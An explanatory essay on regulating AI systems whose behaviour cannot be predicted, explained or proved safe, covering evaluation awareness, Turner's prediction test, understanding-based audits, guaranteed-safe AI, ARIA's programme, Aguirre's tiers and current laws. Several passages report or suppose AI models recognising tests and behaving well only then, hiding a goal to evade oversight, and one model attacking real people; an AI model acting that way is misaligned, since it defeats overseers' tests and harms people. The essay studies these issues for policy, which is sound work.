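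Guide Labs, an American start-up, used a cheaper method for Steerling-8B, which it released in February 2026. The 8-billion-weight model passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, many of them named, so a user can see which concepts led to a word and reduce the influence of some of them. The company says the model achieves about 90% of the ability of comparable models. But an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts apply to a text, and nobody can read that part. Much the same difficulty arose in FICO's credit competition, where a readable model relied on inputs that other people had already calculated.

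Cammarata's experiments with image networks suggest that making a network readable may sometimes involve no trade-off. He retrained InceptionV1, a network from the 2010s, using techniques that engineers later devised to help deep networks learn. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in the network's size or data. If language models behave the same way, the sparse models make the trade-off look larger than it is. But even if every neuron in a network has a clear meaning, people are still far from being able to follow how it reaches its answers.

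### Tests that a model may recognise

If developers can neither prove nor fully explain how a model behaves, they have to rely on testing, and a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in use. Volkswagen's software did not. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars whose engine computers recognised emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel staying still, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. Investigators could find the instructions for this in the code because engineers had written them there. An LLM can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no line of code that an investigator could point to.

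In December 2026 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever this occurs to it. Then only 4% of the tests reveal anything. Out of 300 tests with no failures, just 12 would count, and they would support only this conclusion:

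`(1 − r)^12 = 0.05, so r ≈ 22%`

The developer could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 22% of real cases, whereas 300 informative tests would have supported a limit of 1%. The developer would need about 7,500 tests to lower the limit to 1%.

The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. Suspicion may even make behavior worse, since Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because its reasoning treated them as simulated. Nobody has published how large the effect is. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't state whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

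Developers could estimate this by suppressing the features that represent a test and running the same scenarios again, as the interpretability researchers did with the refusal feature. They could also draw test cases from real use, so that the model has fewer signs of a test to recognise. Regulators that rely on test results should ask for both, and treat a test that finds no problems in an obviously artificial scenario as weak evidence.

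### The value that a strict rule would exclude

No current LLM of commercial quality comes with a proof of good behaviour or a complete explanation, so a rule requiring either would remove all of them from the market. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which puts its value to 82 million adult users at about $97 billion for 2024. Most of that never appears in economic statistics because many people use the free versions. The figure also excludes gains to businesses. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped one company's customer support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Both estimates are based on much weaker models than those of late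 2026.

Users would lose less than the whole amount, because they would switch to the best substitute the rule allowed. If a readable model were worth $80 a month to someone who values the current one at $98, the loss would be $18 a month, or about $18 billion a year for the same 82 million people. If the only permitted models were as limited as OpenAI's sparse ones, the loss would be close to the full $97 billion.

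People can get much of this value without trusting the model's behaviour. A librarian can ask an LLM to write the late-fee program, then read, test and run the one-line rule it produces without knowing anything about the network. Similarly, an independent checker can verify a proof an LLM writes, and a sender can read a draft letter before posting it. Unpredictability matters far more when a company lets the model decide who gets a loan, or gives an agent passwords and an internet connection. A rule that applied only to those uses, rather than to every LLM, would preserve much more of this value.

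## Proposals to license only AI that is predictable, understood or proved safe

Some researchers want rules for powerful models themselves, whatever people use them for. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that safety rules based on a product's use work for aircraft and medicines, but that the same general model could design an aircraft or test a drug, depending on its instructions. They would scrutinise a drone that can carry heavy loads even if its maker only wants it to take family photos. They also find that regulators have no established science for determining how safe an AI model must be. Several proposals would fill that gap by requiring developers to pass a test before releasing a model.

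### Turner's prediction test

Alex Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed testing whether developers can predict their own model. The government gives them a varied set of prompts, perhaps a few hundred, with new ones for every attempt. Without running the model, the developers must forecast the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens for each prompt. They may use other AI systems only if they can predict those systems equally well. They pass if their average error stays below a fixed limit.

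Turner left the exact formula open. A standard measure of error for one prompt is

`error = sum of p × log₂(p / q) over all possible next tokens`

where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the developers' forecast. The error is zero only if every forecast is exactly right. Suppose the prompt is "The borrower returned the book eleven days", and for simplicity the test treats all unlikely tokens as one:

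| Next word | Model | Forecast | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 80% | 60% | +0.33 |
| after | 15% | 30% | −0.15 |
| anything else | 5% | 10% | −0.05 |

The total is 0.13 bits, which would pass if the limit were 0.2. If the developers had instead given "late" 10% and "after" 80%, the error would be about 2 bits. One such miss and nine forecasts as good as the first would average 0.32 bits, and the developers would fail.

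Turner expected that developers could not forecast this precisely without understanding much of how the model works, so companies that wanted to sell models would have to pay for research into understanding them. The test would also discourage unpredictable designs, since they would be harder to get approved. A company that asked for quick approval because it had only slightly changed an old model would have to show that it could still predict the new one. The model would still be worth the effort, because a few hundred forecasts would earn permission to run it millions of times.

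### What the test would ban and what it would miss

Turner admitted the test might be too strict. He thought even a model with two layers and 6.3 million weights would probably fail it without a serious research effort. A small commercial language model has about a thousand times as many weights. He suggested starting with a generous limit and tightening it over time. One reader objected that the rule would ban machine learning. A program that reads handwritten digits might mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8 because of the images it learned from and the random numbers that started its training, and nobody could forecast that by hand. A regulator could exempt such small systems, but not the language models the test is meant for.

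Passing the test would not mean that a model was safe, either, because developers who correctly forecast that their model would do harm would pass. Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability. Developers could also game the test.

A more serious problem is that developers who can predict a model's output on ordinary text may not be able to predict it in the situations that matter. Any English speaker can guess that "late" comes next in the library prompt without knowing anything about the network. A critic of the proposal imagined a highly capable model that hides its own goal and imitates ordinary text almost perfectly to avoid suspicion. Developers could forecast its behaviour by studying text, but their forecasts would fail once the model saw an opportunity to pursue its goal.

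Turner replied that developers could not get the exact probabilities right from general knowledge of text alone. He also suggested asking them to forecast what happens after someone alters the numbers inside the network, which they could not do from statistics about text alone. This is a better test of understanding, and interpretability researchers passed a simple version of it when they swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones.

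On 26 June 2023 Turner dropped his claim that passing the test should be sufficient for release, and instead saw it as one check among several. He also thought governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement altogether because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that training could produce a model that behaves well only to protect a hidden goal. That reason bears on whether the test is needed, but doesn't settle whether anyone could pass it.

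### Hubinger's tests of understanding

Earlier in 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had proposed "understanding-based evaluations", in which an evaluator would examine how well developers understand their model, because a deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour. Developers could choose their own methods. Hubinger doubted that predicting how a model behaves on some tasks would show that developers could predict how it behaves on dangerous ones.

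One alternative he discussed was an auditing game, in which one team secretly trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data.

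A regulator could use these games to compare methods without asking anyone for a complete explanation. A team that finds 18 of 20 planted faults has shown that its methods usually work on faults of that kind. The result is much weaker evidence that they work on faults nobody thought to plant, or on faults that arise unintentionally during training.

### Demanding a proof for each action

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring an AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, so that nobody would have to understand how the AI works. A simple checker would confirm the proof, much as the Linux kernel could check proofs found by untrusted software. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

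*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three things such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not. Katz and colleagues' proofs about ACAS Xu could not rule out collisions because they did not include a world model.

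Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Each minute it adds u cubic metres of water, where u is between 0 and 20, and the town uses w cubic metres, where w is between 5 and 15. The world model for the water level h is

`new h = h + u − w`

The specification requires the level to stay between 100 and 1,000 cubic metres. The verifier allows the AI's choice of u only if the level would remain within these limits for both the highest and the lowest possible use:

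`h + u − 15 ≥ 100`
`h + u − 5 ≤ 1,000`

At a level of 990, the AI may add no more than 15 cubic metres. At 105, it must add at least 10. If it chooses a forbidden amount, the system uses the nearest permitted one. Every level from 100 to 1,000 has at least one permitted choice, so a tank that starts within the limits stays within them whatever the AI chooses. This holds even if the AI is a black box, like the one behind the library's $10 cap.

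The guarantee depends on the figure of 15. If a water main bursts and 25 cubic metres drain away each minute, a tank at 100 drops to 95 even with the pump at full power. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover a burst main.

Dalrymple and colleagues would include this kind of doubt in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each step, a system that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

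`(1 − ε)^n`

With ε at one in a million, the guarantee over the 525,600 minutes in a year is only 59%. With ε at one in a billion, it is 99.95%. But by the arithmetic Butler and Finelli applied to flight software, confirming such a low rate by observation would take about 5,700 years without an error, so engineers would have to justify the number in some other way. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor whether the world model still matches reality, and switch to a simple backup controller if it does not.

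### How strong the guarantee has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The table gives a few steps from their scales.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
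| Specification | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Supporters of these proposals argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Supporters also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

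They argue for modelling the world instead of explaining the AI because the world may be simpler. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much harder to understand. This argument is persuasive for chess and water tanks but less so for a chatbot, whose surroundings include the people who read its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of human behaviour and requiring safety in every case. But if that range includes people who misuse ordinary information, a strict verifier might reject nearly every useful answer.

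The specification is often just as hard to write. Their example for a medical AI is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which restates the goal without giving a verifier anything to check. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces limits in principle as well as in practice. One of his results is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which again limits only the worst case.

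Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants developers to carry the burden of proof. The 2024 paper says that above some level of risk or capability, they should have to provide evidence justifying high confidence in a system's safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Russell has also called for "red lines" that no system may cross, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. These rules are narrower than "do no harm", and an investigator can often tell when a system has broken one, but no one can yet prove beforehand that a language model never will.

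### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats that worry people are in the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's software would not fail on Mars because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. No maker of self-driving cars has a proof that its cars will not crash, although all of them have strong reasons to want one.

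Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google's scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain. Their map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at that level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

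One reply to Dickson is that he attacks a more ambitious plan than the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They suggest, for example, DNA-synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating anybody. But this check covers only pathogens on the list, and they also propose software that would judge the risk of any sequence. Dickson's objection applies fully to that software. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proved limit on the probability of harm, so his complaint that they promise certainty is only partly fair.

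Steve Omohundro replies to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design both programs and machines to be easy to verify. He adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. He mainly wants to protect computers, encryption and other infrastructure from attack by AI.

Another participant in that discussion argued that a developer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns the program itself, but that it is much harder to prove the program will never harm anything else. That proof would need a description of every system the program might reach, since even a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. Omohundro acknowledged a similar problem, that a hostile AI might hide and build its own infrastructure.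 His long-term solution would require all AI systems to run on a single proved infrastructure.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help much before it was too late. AI now writes proofs far faster than people can, which removes one reason formal verification was so expensive. But it has not produced a reliable model of a human body or of what a reader will do with a chatbot's answer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

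### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple began in 2024. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper" like the one on the water tank.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper, because Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann later took over the programme from Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

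The programme has changed its aim as well as dropping a competition. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would instead help society withstand AI-related harm. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper protects people only if nobody can get the same model without going through it.

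The programme now begins with cybersecurity, where specifications are more precise than in medicine or politics. Dalrymple's suggested first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still invited applications from teams that build and verify security-critical components. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its results so far support requiring proofs for parts of the infrastructure around AI, but not for a general model.

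### Aguirre's tiers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would regulate models according to what they can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task. Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of these qualities a system has to a high degree, as set out in the essay's *Appendixes*:

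| Strong qualities | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, with a kill switch and other controls |
| All three, and above the computing limits | Banned | Banned |

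A safety case is an assurance case, like those Kroll recommends, that focuses on safety. Aguirre classed GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The leading AI agents of late 2026 would probably count as strong in all three, so his scheme would require a guarantee that nobody can currently give.

The computing limits are 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 per second for running a model. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would reach the training limit in about 116 days. Aguirre chose computing power because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies make the chips. Governments could lift the ban by international agreement, for example if developers could provide provable guarantees.

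Regulators would need to tighten the limits regularly. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's result after five years with about a hundredth of the computing. He concedes that if the most capable AI became more efficient at the same rate, a fixed limit would not be useful for long.

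He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and hold executives personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape the stricter liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe. These liability rules would take effect sooner than a licensing agency could, and would leave the choice of design to the developer.

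### The gains forgone and the rivals who carry on

Aguirre believes that users would lose little under a strict licence, because they can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack at least one of the three dangerous qualities. Hatfield-Dodds thinks formally verified tools would be uncompetitive with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work of verification is done only once. After researchers have written good specifications and built verifiers, checking another system against them should take much less effort, while thorough testing has to be repeated for each new model. Their argument works for rules that many systems share, such as limits on memory access, but less well when each product needs its own world model.

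Critics of Turner's proposal objected that rival countries could keep developing advanced AI. One compared it to banning nuclear weapons research in the United States in 1943 and leaving the Soviet Union to develop the bomb alone. If advanced AI brought decisive military or economic power, every country would have to give it up together, and any nuclear-armed country could refuse without much fear of being forced to comply.

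Supporters of a moratorium answer that a country gives up nothing of value by not building an unsafe system. A country that builds an AI it cannot control endangers itself, so it has a reason to stop even if its rivals do not. This argument holds if the danger is large and falls on the builder, but a developer can profit from a release that harms everyone else.

Suppose releasing an AI system would earn its developer $10 billion, give users another $20 billion in benefits, and have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society loses $20 billion on average. If the developer is worth $200 billion, it cannot pay more than that in compensation, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. Even under strict liability, it expects to gain $8 billion. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants licensing to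 be used for them instead.

If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $5 billion and banning the release costs society $25 billion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The calculation also changes if another company will release an equally dangerous system anyway, because a developer that holds back its own system gives up all of that system's benefits without removing the rival's risk.

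An agreement could solve this if countries could check that others were keeping it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that inspection helped make nuclear treaties possible, and that rivals could check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Governments have given up profitable technology before. They agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, even though the substitutes cost more. Those substitutes still kept food cold, but Aguirre and his critics disagree about whether Tool AI would be an equally good replacement for AGI.

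### What frontier-AI laws ask for instead

Current laws on the most capable models require much less than these proposals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before those powers took effect, Aguirre objected that the Act governs what companies offer in Europe and does not stop anyone from developing AGI.

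California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to a licence. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

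These laws require test results, documents and incident reports. None requires developers to forecast a model's outputs, explain how it works or prove that it is safe. This approach is closer to Kroll's idea of making people justify their judgement that a system is fit for use. Under SB 53, a company largely sets its own standard, so it could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Legislators could close that gap by requiring a regulator to approve each safety case, as Aguirre proposes. Janků and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could make in such a case: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first becomes harder to make as models improve, and the regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough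 for the others.
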